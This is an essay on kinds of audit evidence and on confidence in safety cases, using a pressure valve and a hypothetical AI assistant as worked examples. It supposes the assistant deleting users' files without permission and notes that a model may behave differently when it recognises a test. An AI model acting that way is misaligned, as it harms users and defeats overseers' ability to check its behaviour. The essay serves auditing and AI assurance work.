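# Direct observation, testimony and inference as evidence in safety audits, and their use for AI systems

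## The three kinds of audit evidence

An audit checks claims about a system or organisation against evidence and stated criteria. A claim might be that a tank can hold its rated pressure, or that staff followed a procedure. Accountants audit company accounts, government auditors examine how public bodies run their programmes, and safety auditors examine chemical plants, airlines and now AI systems. The audited organisation is called the auditee, and for an AI system it is usually the developer.

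An auditor can support a claim by direct observation, testimony or inference. In direct observation, she perceives or measures the claimed fact herself. In testimony, she relies on someone else's statement of it. In inference, she reasons from something she observed or was told to a different claim that it makes more probable. Most audits mix all three, often within a single argument, and it is easy to lose track of which kind of evidence supports a claim. The difference matters because each kind can fail in a different way. An observer can look at an unrepresentative moment, a witness can be mistaken or lying, and an inference can depend on a resemblance between two cases that doesn't hold.

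### A valve and an assistant

A pressure-relief valve opens by itself when the pressure in a vessel reaches a set value, to let out steam or gas before the vessel bursts. Suppose the claim is that the valve on a particular boiler opens at its set pressure of 10 bar. The auditor could check this by direct observation, watching the valve lift as a technician raises the pressure and the gauge reaches 10.

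Suppose instead that a contractor tested the valve in March, and the auditor reads his signed statement that it lifted at 10 bar. The statement is testimony, and because she didn't see the test herself, she has to rely on the contractor's competence and honesty. Or suppose nobody has tested this valve, but forty others of the same model lifted at the right pressure, and she infers that this one will too. She then needs some reason to think that this valve is like the forty in age and upkeep as well as in design.

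A claim about the future requires inference, even when it is based on direct observation. An auditor can see a valve open during a test this morning, but whether it will open next winter also depends on how corrosion affects the spring in the meantime.

Suppose the auditor is checking the claim that a deployed AI assistant does not delete users' files without permission. The assistant is a program, built on a language model, that can act on a user's computer, for example by sorting the documents in a folder, and customers are already using it. The auditor could give the assistant a cluttered folder, ask it to tidy up, and watch the file system to see whether any file disappears before the user has agreed. She could read a letter in which the developer's head of safety states that no customer has ever lost a file in this way. Or she could run two thousand trial tasks, find no unauthorised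 deletions, and infer that the assistant will behave the same way with real customers.

The assistant is a harder case than the valve because the claim about it covers every user and every session, including future ones. The auditor can directly observe only that the assistant deleted nothing without permission in a particular session with a particular folder, so she must infer the full claim. Refuting the claim is much easier because she doesn't need to generalise. The claim is false if she sees the deployed assistant delete even one file without the user's permission.

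The auditor also has to know beforehand what counts as permission. If she has not settled whether "clean up this folder" authorises the assistant to delete duplicates, she can watch a deletion from start to finish and still not know whether it was authorised. The audit's stated criteria should settle this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes criteria as the required or desired state against which auditors compare what they find.

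### Where the distinction comes from

The division into observation, testimony and inference combines parts from government auditing, financial auditing and the law of evidence, and the parts do not fit together perfectly.

GAO's standards for government audits, known as the Yellow Book, sort evidence by its form and how the auditor collects it. Physical evidence comes from the auditor's own inspection or observation of people, property or events. Documentary evidence is information that already exists, such as letters, contracts, spreadsheets and database extracts. Testimonial evidence comes from inquiries, interviews, focus groups and questionnaires. The Yellow Book treats computation, comparison and rational argument as ways to analyze any of this evidence, rather than listing inference as a separate type. Graduate School USA's training page for government auditors, *The Different Types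 of Evidence in Auditing and Legal Contexts*, does count "analytical evidence" as a fourth type, and notes that its quality depends heavily on the auditor's skill. The Yellow Book's arrangement seems better, because auditors draw inferences from evidence after they have collected it.

Financial auditors have standards that approach the matter through procedures. Two are useful here: FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), which is the British version of an international standard, and PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which comes from the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Both list much the same activities:

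- inspection of records or assets;
- observation of a process while other people perform it;
- confirmation, in which a third party writes directly to the auditor;
- recalculation, which checks the arithmetic;
- reperformance, in which the auditor carries out a control (a check that the company runs on itself) again;
- analytical procedures, which look for implausible relationships in the data;
- inquiry, which means asking people who should know.

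Both standards also rank evidence by reliability. PCAOB treats evidence that the auditor obtained directly as generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. FRC has almost the same rule, but its lower category is evidence obtained "indirectly or by inference". In its example, watching a control in operation ranks above asking somebody about it. Asking somebody yields testimony, so testimony and inference both fall into the lower category, which covers everything that is not first-hand.

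Grouping testimony and inference together is too coarse for a safety audit, because doubts about each are resolved differently. If the auditor doubts the contractor's statement about the valve, she checks whether he was there, what instrument he used and who pays him. If she doubts the inference from the forty other valves, she needs to know more about the valves, not the contractor. The ranking of evidence by reliability is also only a rule of thumb. FRC warns that generalisations about reliability have important exceptions, such as an independent source who does not know the subject.

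Lawyers distinguish direct evidence, which proves a fact without any inference, from circumstantial evidence, which proves it by inference from other facts. The guide for investigators by the International Anti-Corruption Resource Center (IACRC) lists an eyewitness's statement, a cancelled cheque for a bribe and a confession as direct evidence. Lawyers call evidence direct if it would settle the fact when believed, whereas an auditor calls it direct only if she perceived the fact herself. If the contractor saw the valve lift and says so, a lawyer therefore has direct evidence that it lifted, but an auditor has testimony.

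Inference can be as strong as the other two kinds of evidence. *Determining Facts*, a law review article on what it calls the myth of direct evidence, cites the US Supreme Court's remark in *Holland v. United States* (1954) that circumstantial evidence is "intrinsically no different from testimonial evidence" in reliability. Good test results from similar valves may well be stronger evidence than the testimony of a careless contractor who was in the room.

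The law also restricts hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that what it states is true. The main reason is that the other side cannot cross-examine someone who is absent. One of the exceptions is relevant to auditors. According to HSE's *Key rules of evidence*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, a defendant's informal admission counts as evidence of what it admits, even though it falls under the hearsay rule. The defendant may still try to explain it away.

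Mautz (1958), in *Nature and Reliability of Audit Evidence*, pointed out that auditors, unlike lawyers, work without rules of evidence and without an opponent who argues the other side. With no rule against hearsay, an auditor may read a contractor's statement, an email that quotes it, or a slide that summarises the email, and she has to question that evidence herself. It helps to find out whether a witness knows something at first hand, heard it from someone else or merely supposes it, a distinction that IACRC draws when it weighs what witnesses say. For example, a developer's head of safety may write that the assistant never deletes files without asking. She may have read every customer complaint, heard it from an engineer, or reasoned that it must be true because the team trained the assistant to ask. Her letter could have the same wording in all three cases, but in the last her testimony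 is really her own inference, and the auditor has not seen the grounds for it.

Some older writers come close to dividing evidence into observation, testimony and inference. According to Michael and Adler's *Real Proof* (1952), a study of how juries come to know facts, lawyers traditionally spoke of real, testimonial and circumstantial evidence, where "real" evidence is the thing itself, shown to the jury. Six years later Mautz sorted audit evidence in a similar way. Real evidence was what the auditor had examined, testimonial evidence was what other people had told her orally or in writing, and indirect evidence included documents, records and events from which she formed her opinion. Neither the Yellow Book nor the two financial standards adopts this scheme. Mautz's version still differs from the three-way division in one respect, because his third class contains objects, such as ledgers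 and files, whereas inference is a step in reasoning that an auditor can take from any object.

Schum (2013) counts missing evidence as a separate form of evidence, alongside tangible things, testimony and accepted facts from authoritative records. FRC likewise treats managers' refusal to make a representation, which is a formal statement of fact to the auditor, as audit evidence. The three kinds can cover this case, because the auditor observes the refusal directly and infers from it, with due caution, that the managers may not believe the statement they refused to make.

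### Asking and watching

Two warnings recur in the financial standards. One concerns testimony and the other observation.

Auditors get testimony by inquiry, and FRC warns that inquiry alone ordinarily does not provide sufficient evidence that the accounts are free of a material misstatement, or that a control works. PCAOB leaves out the "ordinarily" when the people answering belong to the company. FRC adds that inquiry may well produce evidence that a misstatement does exist. This asymmetry is sensible because people have less reason to invent answers that hurt them. If a developer says that its assistant has deleted customers' files without asking, the auditor can put a good deal of weight on the admission. A denial may be true, but it is weaker evidence because any developer would like to give that answer, and the auditor would probably have heard it whether or not files had been deleted.

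Testimony also varies widely in quality, and GAO lists some of the reasons. People who can speak freely are generally more reliable than people who are intimidated. An unbiased person with direct knowledge is a better source than a biased one with partial knowledge, and a knowledgeable third party is better than the audited organisation's management. When the organisation's officials supply information, the auditor should also find out how they checked it. In the assistant's case, this is probably the most useful thing to ask. Asking "How do you know?" can lead the auditor from a bare assurance to complaint files, deletion logs or test reports to examine.

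An auditor can also ask people to put their assurances in writing. This helps confirm what they said in conversation, and a signature makes the statement harder to disown later. But a written assurance is still testimony, because it is the same statement from the same person.

Statements about intentions pose a further problem because they concern things the auditor cannot yet observe. For example, the developer may promise that the next version of the assistant will still ask before it deletes anything, when that version does not exist yet. FRC recognises that there may be little evidence to corroborate what management says it intends, and suggests looking at three things: whether management has carried out its stated intentions in the past, what reasons it gives for the plan, and whether it is able to carry out the plan. The auditor can use these to infer how likely the developer is to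 keep its promise, though they do not confirm it.

FRC and PCAOB both warn, in nearly the same words, that an observation covers only the time at which the auditor makes it, and that people may do a job differently because she is there. In a stock count, the standard example, staff may count every box while the auditor watches and go back to estimating when she leaves. Graduate School USA adds that somebody may have staged the conditions. For example, a plant manager who expects a visit can have the relief valve cleaned the day before. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently for that reason.

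If a valve is cleaned on Monday and lifts at 10 bar on Tuesday, the observation of Tuesday's test is still true, but the cleaning weakens the inference that the valve would lift at 10 bar on an ordinary day. Similarly, an auditor who watches an AI assistant ask politely for permission has a true observation of that session, but it may be weaker evidence than she thinks of how the assistant behaves in deployment.

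### How the kind depends on the claim

The same piece of evidence can be of different kinds, depending on which claim the auditor uses it for. Logs are the clearest example.

Suppose the assistant's system writes a line to a log whenever the assistant deletes a file, and one line reads "14:02, deleted report.docx, user approval yes." An auditor can confirm that the log contains this line by direct observation, since she only has to open the log and look. If she claims that the assistant deleted report.docx at 14:02 with the user's approval, she is relying on testimony, in this case a report written by the logging software. If she claims that the assistant will ask for approval next time, she is making an inference, and this line alone is weak support for it.

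The middle case, a record made by a logging program, can reasonably be grouped with testimony for this purpose, although the program has no beliefs and cannot lie. The auditor relies on the record much as she would rely on a record-keeper's notes, and has to check similar things: whether the program could detect the deletion, whether it records every deletion, what makes it write "yes" in the approval field, and whether anybody could have edited the file since. The honesty in question is that of the people who built, configured and kept the log. Financial auditing standards treat company records similarly. PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produced, or the company's controls over it, before using it as evidence.

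Completeness is easy to neglect. FRC explains why with the example of accounts payable, the money that a company owes its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated its debts can test the debts in the books. If she suspects that it has understated them, she should look instead at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements, because nobody entered the missing debts in the books. The assistant's log has the same weakness. The auditor can check whether the deletions recorded in it had approval, but to find deletions that bypassed the log, she would have to start with backups or with users who are missing files.

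According to Michael and Adler, jurors who read a document directly perceive that it appears to state something, and from this they infer that it does state it. To conclude that the statement is true, they must also be satisfied that the author is credible, which Michael and Adler think complicates the inference enormously. They also note that a party may put a document before the jury so that the jury can infer something the author never stated. The document then serves as evidence in the same way as any other physical object, and the author's credibility doesn't matter. For example, if an auditor finds forty inspection sheets for forty valves, supposedly from forty different days, all in the same ink and with the same spelling mistake, she can infer from their appearance that somebody filled them in at one sitting, even if she believes nothing written on them.

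This is why "documentary evidence", a perfectly good heading for a filing cabinet, does not name a fourth kind here. A document falls under observation, testimony or inference according to the claim:

| Document | What the auditor can observe in it | What she takes on someone's word, or on a machine's record | What she might infer from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve test certificate | The certificate exists and gives 10 bar | The valve lifted at 10 bar in March | The valve will lift at 10 bar next winter |
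| Developer's written policy on deletions | The policy requires the user's consent | The policy is in force | The assistant follows the policy |
| Deletion log | The log shows approval for each entry | Users approved those deletions | The assistant will ask in future |
| Customer's complaint | A customer complained about a lost file | The assistant deleted the file | Other customers have lost files too |

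The policy in the second row probably misleads people most often. Its text is very strong evidence that the developer has a policy on deletions, but it shows only what somebody wanted, not whether the assistant deletes files without permission. FRC makes a similar point about bonds. The certificate can be direct evidence that the asset exists, but may be no evidence of who owns it or what it is worth.

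Test results can likewise be direct observation for one claim and a basis for inference for another. An auditor who has tested ten valves has directly observed how those ten behaved. Whether she can draw conclusions about the other three hundred in the plant depends on how she chose the ten. Testing the ten rustiest is sensible, but the PCAOB says auditors cannot project results from specially selected items to the whole population. Projection requires a representative sample, and the GAO says statistical sampling generally gives stronger evidence for this purpose than other selection methods. If she tests every valve, she can report how the plant's valves behave on test without projecting.

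### Is any observation free of inference?

An old objection is that direct observation does not exist. When the auditor "sees" that the valve opened at 10 bar, she sees only a needle in front of a number. She assumes that the gauge is accurate, that its pipe is not blocked, and that the hiss came from this valve and not the one beside it. The problem is worse with the assistant, because she never sees a file at all, only a list that the operating system has drawn on a screen. If every perception already involves reasoning, then observation is inference that people have stopped noticing, and there are only two kinds of evidence, or even one.

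The objection has had distinguished supporters, though the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, whom Michael and Adler quote, took both sides. He held that "no logical process is employed" when a jury examines a physical exhibit, and that the jury simply apprehends the thing. But when discussing witnesses, he denied that anyone can scientifically separate inference from original perception. A federal appeals court went just as far in 1950, describing even our most immediate sense impressions as "conclusions". Michael and Adler think this confuses applying a concept with inferring one proposition from another. Seeing a needle as a needle requires a concept, so perception does have an intellectual component, but they don't count applying that concept as an inference.

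They concede part of the objection. On their analysis, a juror knows without inference only how a thing appears. Moving from "this appears to be such and such" to "this is such and such" is already an inference, even when the thing is lying on the table. But they maintain that nobody can infer anything without some knowledge to infer it from, and that if each premise needed its own proof, no proof could begin. So some propositions have to be accepted without proof, either because somebody perceived them or because everyone concerned is willing to assume them.

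An audit can start from observations that both sides accept, even if a philosopher could still doubt them. In English criminal courts, the parties can formally admit facts under the Criminal Justice Act 1967. HSE treats a formal admission as conclusive, but not an informal one. A party that refuses to admit a fact that is not really in dispute may have to pay the other side's costs of proving it. Auditors usually establish agreed facts less formally. If the auditor and the plant manager both see that the gauge shows 10 bar when the valve opens, and neither doubts the gauge, they can treat the valve's opening at 10 bar as an observed fact and move on.

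If the manager doubts the gauge, the pressure is again a claim that needs support. The auditor might get a calibration certificate, which is testimony, or compare the gauge with a second one. Only the needle's position still counts as directly observed. The line between observation and inference therefore depends on what is in dispute. The definition of direct observation allows for this because it requires only that no *further* inference is needed.

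One weakness of this reply is that two parties can agree on something false. The people who rely on an audit, such as the boiler's operators or the assistant's users, usually had no say in what the auditor and the auditee took for granted. Agreement is a good reason to stop arguing about the gauge, but the gauge may still be inaccurate, and an auditor who lets the auditee choose all the starting points has conceded a lot. She should write down her assumptions so that an outsider can challenge them. With the assistant, one such assumption is that the version she watched is the version customers have. Developers replace their models often, and if they replaced this one the week before her visit ended, she may have accurately observed a different version from the one customers have.

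## How evidence supports a safety claim

In many industries, a dangerous system must have a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. The safety case sets out the assumptions, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. The organisation that runs the system usually writes it, and the auditor looks for weak points.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a review for NASA, traces safety cases to Britain in the 1970s. An official committee had observed that detailed rules about precautions were not making workplaces safe. Firms complied without thinking, and the rules took so long to make that they were often out of date when they took effect. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their own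 precautions. Offshore oil installations, railways and, in the United States, some medical devices now have safety cases. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), safety cases are also becoming central to AI governance.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and drones that use machine learning. They divide a case into claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are statements about the system that are either true or false. Evidence is the factual material that the case rests on, such as test reports. Arguments are the rules that justify moving from the evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one. A claim asserted without support counts as an assumption.

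The main claim is usually too vague to test, so the author makes it more precise and splits it into smaller claims. Suppose the main claim is that the deployed assistant does not delete users' files without permission. The author might first define "permission", for example as a click on "yes" in a prompt that names the file. She might then split the claim by the ways a file can disappear: the assistant can move it to the bin, erase it with a typed command, or save an empty file over it. She also needs what the templates call a side claim, which states that this list is complete. If the assistant can also destroy files by synchronising an empty folder, the main claim could be false even if she proves all three parts.

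An auditor can object to a safety case in two ways, which Bloomfield and colleagues call rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, if a developer claims that its AI assistant doesn't delete files, an auditor might learn that a customer's files vanished overnight. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that the test software ignores typed commands. This discovery doesn't show that the assistant deletes files, but it leaves the claim unsupported, so the developer has to fix the argument or test again.

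### Which claim the evidence reaches

The templates restrict where evidence may enter a case, in a step called evidence incorporation. Evidence may attach only to a claim that it directly demonstrates, by which Bloomfield and colleagues mean a claim that everyone concerned accepts as a fact. The author must write out any further inference as a separate step.

Take the developer's report on two thousand trial tasks, in which nobody found an unauthorised deletion. It is tempting to draw a line straight from the report to the claim about customers. Under this rule, the report can support only something like "in 2,000 trial tasks in May, the monitoring software recorded no deletion by version 4.2 without a prior approval." To get from there to the claim about customers, the author has to add at least four more claims:

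- the monitoring software detects every way of deleting a file;
- version 4.2 is the version that customers have;
- the trial tasks resemble what customers ask for;
- the assistant behaves the same way outside a trial.

Without the rule, an author could make all four inferences without noticing. Once the author writes them down, the auditor can see that they need different evidence. She can check the version number in an afternoon and compare the trial tasks with a sample of real requests, but the last claim is much harder to support.

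The templates also separate what a piece of evidence appears to show from whether it is trustworthy. To support the trustworthiness of its test report, the developer might show that competent people ran the tests and that nobody could alter the results afterwards. But that evidence also has to be trustworthy, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the process "could get horribly recursive". In practice it has to stop at facts that neither side disputes.

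In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) build a similar rule into Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and assessing safety cases. They distinguish a claim about "something measured", which describes what the evidence is, from a claim about "something useful", which describes what it means for safety. For example, software testers can measure how much of a program's code their tests exercised. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that never runs in normal operation but that a fault might trigger. The safety case's author needs a theory of testing to get from the measured claim to the useful one.

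During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in planes that returned from combat to decide where to add armour. Although the fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines only 1.11, the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines. The count left out every plane that had been lost, so it showed where a plane could take the most damage and still return. The low figure for engines suggested that planes hit there had crashed.

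A developer's deletion logs could mislead in the same way. Suppose the assistant sends its log to the developer only when a session ends normally. If it deletes a file that the computer needs and the machine crashes, that log never arrives, and the logs the developer does receive show no sign of the deletion.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want every step above the evidence to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Rushby (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* that this is needed because a premise is missing if the smaller claims merely suggest the larger one. Whoever makes the argument should add that premise if they know it, and if they don't, they cannot say how big the gap is.

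One missing premise is that the assistant treats customers' files as it treated the files in the trials. Adding this premise helps make the step deductive, but it gives no reason to be more confident in the conclusion. The doubt is now about the premise, where an auditor can see and challenge it. Lee and colleagues argue that AI pushes safety cases away from deduction and towards statistical inference, because developers find out what a model can do after they train it. This doesn't seem to be a serious conflict, because an author can make the upper steps deductive and still need statistics to support the premise about customers' files.

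### Weighing one piece of evidence

After an auditor identifies which claim her evidence supports, she still has to judge how strong that support is. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a claim may be highly probable given the evidence only because the auditor was already confident in it, in which case the evidence has contributed little.

The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

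likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not help decide the question, and a higher ratio means stronger support. The statistician I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio to measure the weight of evidence, an idea from his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Rushby adds that this approach is practical because people find it easier to estimate the probability of an observation given a claim about the world than the probability of the claim given the observation.

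The auditor updates her belief using odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' theorem, her new odds equal her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an auditor starts out thinking it 50% likely (odds of 1) that an AI assistant never deletes files without permission. The developer's head of safety then assures her that it never does. She puts the probability of hearing this assurance at 0.98 if the claim is true, because a cautious lawyer might occasionally block it, and at 0.60 if the claim is false. Multiplying her odds by the ratio 0.98/0.60, or about 1.63, raises her belief from 50% to 62%.

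Suppose that instead of asking, she runs the assistant through a set of tasks many times, and it passes if the monitoring software reports no unauthorised deletion. If the claim is true, the assistant passes with probability 0.95, because the software sometimes raises a false alarm. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.10. The ratio is 9.5, so a pass raises her belief in the claim from 50% to about 90%.

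Both the passed test and the developer's assurance were very likely if the claim was true. The test is much stronger evidence because the assistant would probably have failed it if the claim was false, whereas the developer would probably have given its assurance anyway. Auditing standards also prefer evidence that the auditor obtains directly, but the test is stronger here only because of these particular numbers. If almost any assistant would pass the test, an assurance from someone who rarely gives false ones would be better evidence.

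The auditor's starting confidence also matters. If she had begun at 90%, the same weak assurance alone would have raised it to 94%. Rushby's own example, which uses numbers he says he "plucked from the air", shows the same effect. In his model, a correct program passes its tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33.07% of the time, a ratio of only about 3. Yet a program that passes is 99.49% likely to be correct, because he assumed it was about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing.

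The tests in Rushby's model are weak largely because of the test oracle, the means of judging whether each result is a pass. When he adds a prior check that the specification is clear enough to test against, incorrect programs pass only 13.33% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5. For the assistant, the monitoring software is the oracle, so improving it may help more than running extra tasks.

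### Why a witness might be wrong

The developer's assurance is weak evidence because there is a 0.60 chance of hearing it even if the claim is false. The evidence scholar David Schum's work on testimony helps explain that number. *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (Secular Frontier, 2016), a blog post that applies his scheme, starts by distinguishing a report of an event from the event itself. *Knowledge, probability, and credibility* (Schum, 1989) treats the step from the report to the event as a cascaded inference, a chain in which each link depends on the one before.

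In an audit, the strength of testimony depends mainly on the witness's access, accuracy and honesty. Access means that she was in a position to learn the fact. Accuracy depends on how well she could observe and on what Schum calls objectivity, which means forming a belief from what she observed rather than from what she expected or wanted. Honesty means that she believes what she says. Each of the three needs different checks. A lecture slide, *Tests of testimonial credibility (Schum)* (1998), lists the conditions of observation, the witness's expectations, her stakes in the matter and any earlier statements that contradict her current one.

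Some more invented numbers show how the links produce the 0.60. Suppose the assistant has been deleting files. There is a 50% chance that the head of safety doesn't know, perhaps because complaints go to a support team that never tells her. In that case, she gives her assurance with probability 0.98, as she would if the claim were true. There is a 50% chance that she knows, and then she gives the assurance anyway with probability 0.22. The total probability that she gives the assurance is (0.5 × 0.98) + (0.5 × 0.22) = 0.60.

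If the auditor knew that the head of safety would never lie, the second part would be zero and the 0.60 would fall to 0.49. The assurance would then raise belief from 50% to 67%, only slightly more than before. If the auditor found instead that complaints reliably reach the head of safety, so that the chance of the head of safety not knowing about a deletion fell from 50% to 10%, the total would be about 0.30 and belief would rise to 77%. With these numbers, the auditor gains more by asking how the head of safety would hear about a deletion than by investigating her character.

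### Does testimony need independent support?

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs her own evidence that a speaker is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* frames the question as whether testimony is a basic source of justification or gets its authority entirely from perception, memory and inference. David Hume and Thomas Reid, both eighteenth-century Scots, are the classic opponents in this debate.

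Hume thought that testimony deserves belief only because experience shows that reports of a given sort usually match the facts. On this view, an auditor should trust a contractor's valve certificates as far as such certificates have proved accurate before. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that a hearer may rely on this unless she has a reason for doubt. He could point to children, who learn almost everything by believing adults before they can check what they are told.

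One objection to Hume is that nobody has personally checked enough reports. Even the auditor's records of which certificates proved right consist largely of what other people told her. The objection to Reid is that his rule seems to excuse gullibility. *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony* argues that hearers usually have reasons for believing what they are told, contrary to an assumption behind much of this debate. These reasons come from what hearers already believe about the type of testimony, the situation, the speaker's character and the likely truth of the statement.

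The two views give different advice when an auditor knows very little about a witness. If a plant worker she has never met mentions that the relief valve stuck last week, Reid would let her believe him for now, while Hume would want to know how often such remarks prove correct. The views differ much less about the developer's assurance. The developer profits if the auditor believes it, which is a reason for doubt, so even a follower of Reid should look for independent support.

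If Hume is right, testimony is a kind of inference, but it still makes sense for auditors to treat it separately because a witness, unlike a pressure gauge, can lie. A speaker also takes responsibility for what they say. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Kant's example of a man who packs a suitcase to make an onlooker think he is leaving. He has given her misleading evidence, but unlike a man who says "I am leaving town", he has not asked her to take his word for it. Similarly, a developer is answerable for a signed statement about deletions in a way that it is not for an impression the auditor formed while walking around the office.

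### When two sources share an error

Suppose the auditor has both the assurance and the test result. If the two are independent given whether the claim is true, she can multiply their likelihood ratios. The result is 1.63 × 9.5, or about 15.5, which raises her confidence in the claim from 50% to about 94%.

Independence here requires, among other things, that if the claim is false and the test has missed the problem, the head of safety is no more likely than usual to miss it too. That could easily be false. Suppose the test and the head of safety both rely on the same logging software, which doesn't record deletions made by typed command, and this gap is the only reason a bad assistant ever passes. Whenever the test misses the problem, the head of safety sees the same clean log and gives her assurance with probability 0.98, exactly as she would if the claim were true. Once the test result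 is in, her assurance therefore has a ratio of 1, and belief stays at 90%. If the overlap were partial, so that she gave the assurance in those cases with probability 0.80, belief would rise to 92%.

A shared error misleads an auditor more when both sources look strong. Passing two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9.5, would raise belief in the safety claim from 50% to 99%. If both tests depend on the same faulty log, the second pass adds no evidence and belief should stay at 90%, though the auditor may mistake it for an independent check.

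Bloomfield and Rushby derive a rule for choosing a second piece of evidence. The first piece has already brought belief to some level, and the second multiplies that level by this factor:

P(second | claim true and first) / P(second | first)

The factor is large when the second result would be surprising given only the first, but not surprising if the claim is true. In the independent version of the example, the auditor who has seen the test pass already expects the assurance with probability 0.944, so the factor is 0.98/0.944, or about 1.04. The assurance therefore raises her confidence in the claim only from 90% to 94%. The results of another round of similar tests are rarely surprising either. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, in which a tool examines a program's code without running it. For the assistant, the auditor could compare users'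 backups with their current files, because that check does not depend on the log.

### How doubt accumulates

Corroboration reduces doubt because either source might expose a false claim, whereas a chain of reasoning increases doubt because every step has to hold. Suppose an argument has three steps and the auditor is 90% confident in each. In the worst case, the three 10% doubts concern entirely different situations and add up to 30%, so she can guarantee only 70% confidence in the conclusion. If the steps are independent, her confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. She keeps the full 90% only if the three doubts coincide completely.

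If an argument has ten steps and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35% if the steps are independent, and could be as low as zero if they are not. The four extra claims behind the report on two thousand trials must also all be true, so a developer can have an excellent test report and still have a weak safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, rework an AI example published by other researchers. The claim is that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week. This requires the operator to detect any new cyber attack within a day, update the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more day. Those researchers' confidence in the three stages was 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so adding them guarantees no minimum confidence in the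 claim, while multiplying the confidences gives about 22%. Multiplication is exact here because each figure assumes that the earlier stages worked.

### The dispute over numbers

Calculating such figures for a real safety case is controversial. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example on each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have exposed the misunderstanding. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

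Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They tried to reproduce each method's worked example, then varied it to see whether the answer stayed sensible. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. Two of the other three had no worked example, and the third had an unsuitable one. Bloomfield and Rushby are therefore wrong to say that Graydon and Holloway found implausible results from all of the methods, although the review didn't show that the other three are reliable.

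One counterexample uses the argument that a system is safe because its designers have dealt with every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90% to 86%. In another counterexample, a method that averages its inputs was applied to two claims, one held with 95% confidence and the other with 50%, giving an overall confidence of 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each held with 95% confidence, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

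The proponents had little evidence that their methods worked. One team tested its method on thirty-one master's students and used some of the same data both to set it up and to check it. Another surveyed twenty-one safety experts, thirteen of whom agreed that the team's approach would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

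Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 method is partly a reply to this review. They had earlier recommended the two calculations for chains, adding doubts and multiplying confidences, but they no longer do so for general use, because these ignore the reasons why an argument has several parts. In the new method, the assessor first decides whether the argument is logically sound, and calculates confidence only if it is. She then chooses a formula according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby's own illustration uses three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

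| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their doubts may be unrelated or opposed | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, with the later two revised to 89% and 95% given the earlier ones | 76% |
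| Each covers a separate part of the concerns, of equal weight | Take the average | 85% |
| They address the same concerns and overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | Subtract the product of the doubts from 1 | 99.7% |

The range from 55% to 99.7% comes almost entirely from the choice of formula. Checking whether independence holds therefore matters more than deciding whether a claim deserves 85% or 90%.

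The new method handles the hazard list better. If confidence in the list falls to 0.01%, confidence in safety collapses too, and the assessor should have rejected the argument as unsound before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same answer to another of the review's examples, in which many strong claims mask a very weak one. They say nobody should have accepted the weak claim as true. They call the example of splitting a claim into ten parts contrived. They reply that such an argument usually divides along natural lines, and that an assessor would be less confident in a tenth of a test campaign than in the whole. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the difficult decisions to the assessor's judgement. The average is also suspect when the larger claim requires every part to hold, because confidence in the whole then can't exceed confidence in the weakest part, however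 high the average is.

In another of the paper's examples, a second source of evidence lowers the assessor's confidence even though it agrees with the first. The paper combines 95% confidence from testing with 90% from static analysis to get 99.5%. It then multiplies by 90%, the confidence that the two sources are diverse and independent enough, and gets 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. The paper takes this to mean that diversity adds little when the assessor doubts the sources' independence, but its own formula for sources that overlap completely would have kept the figure at 95%.

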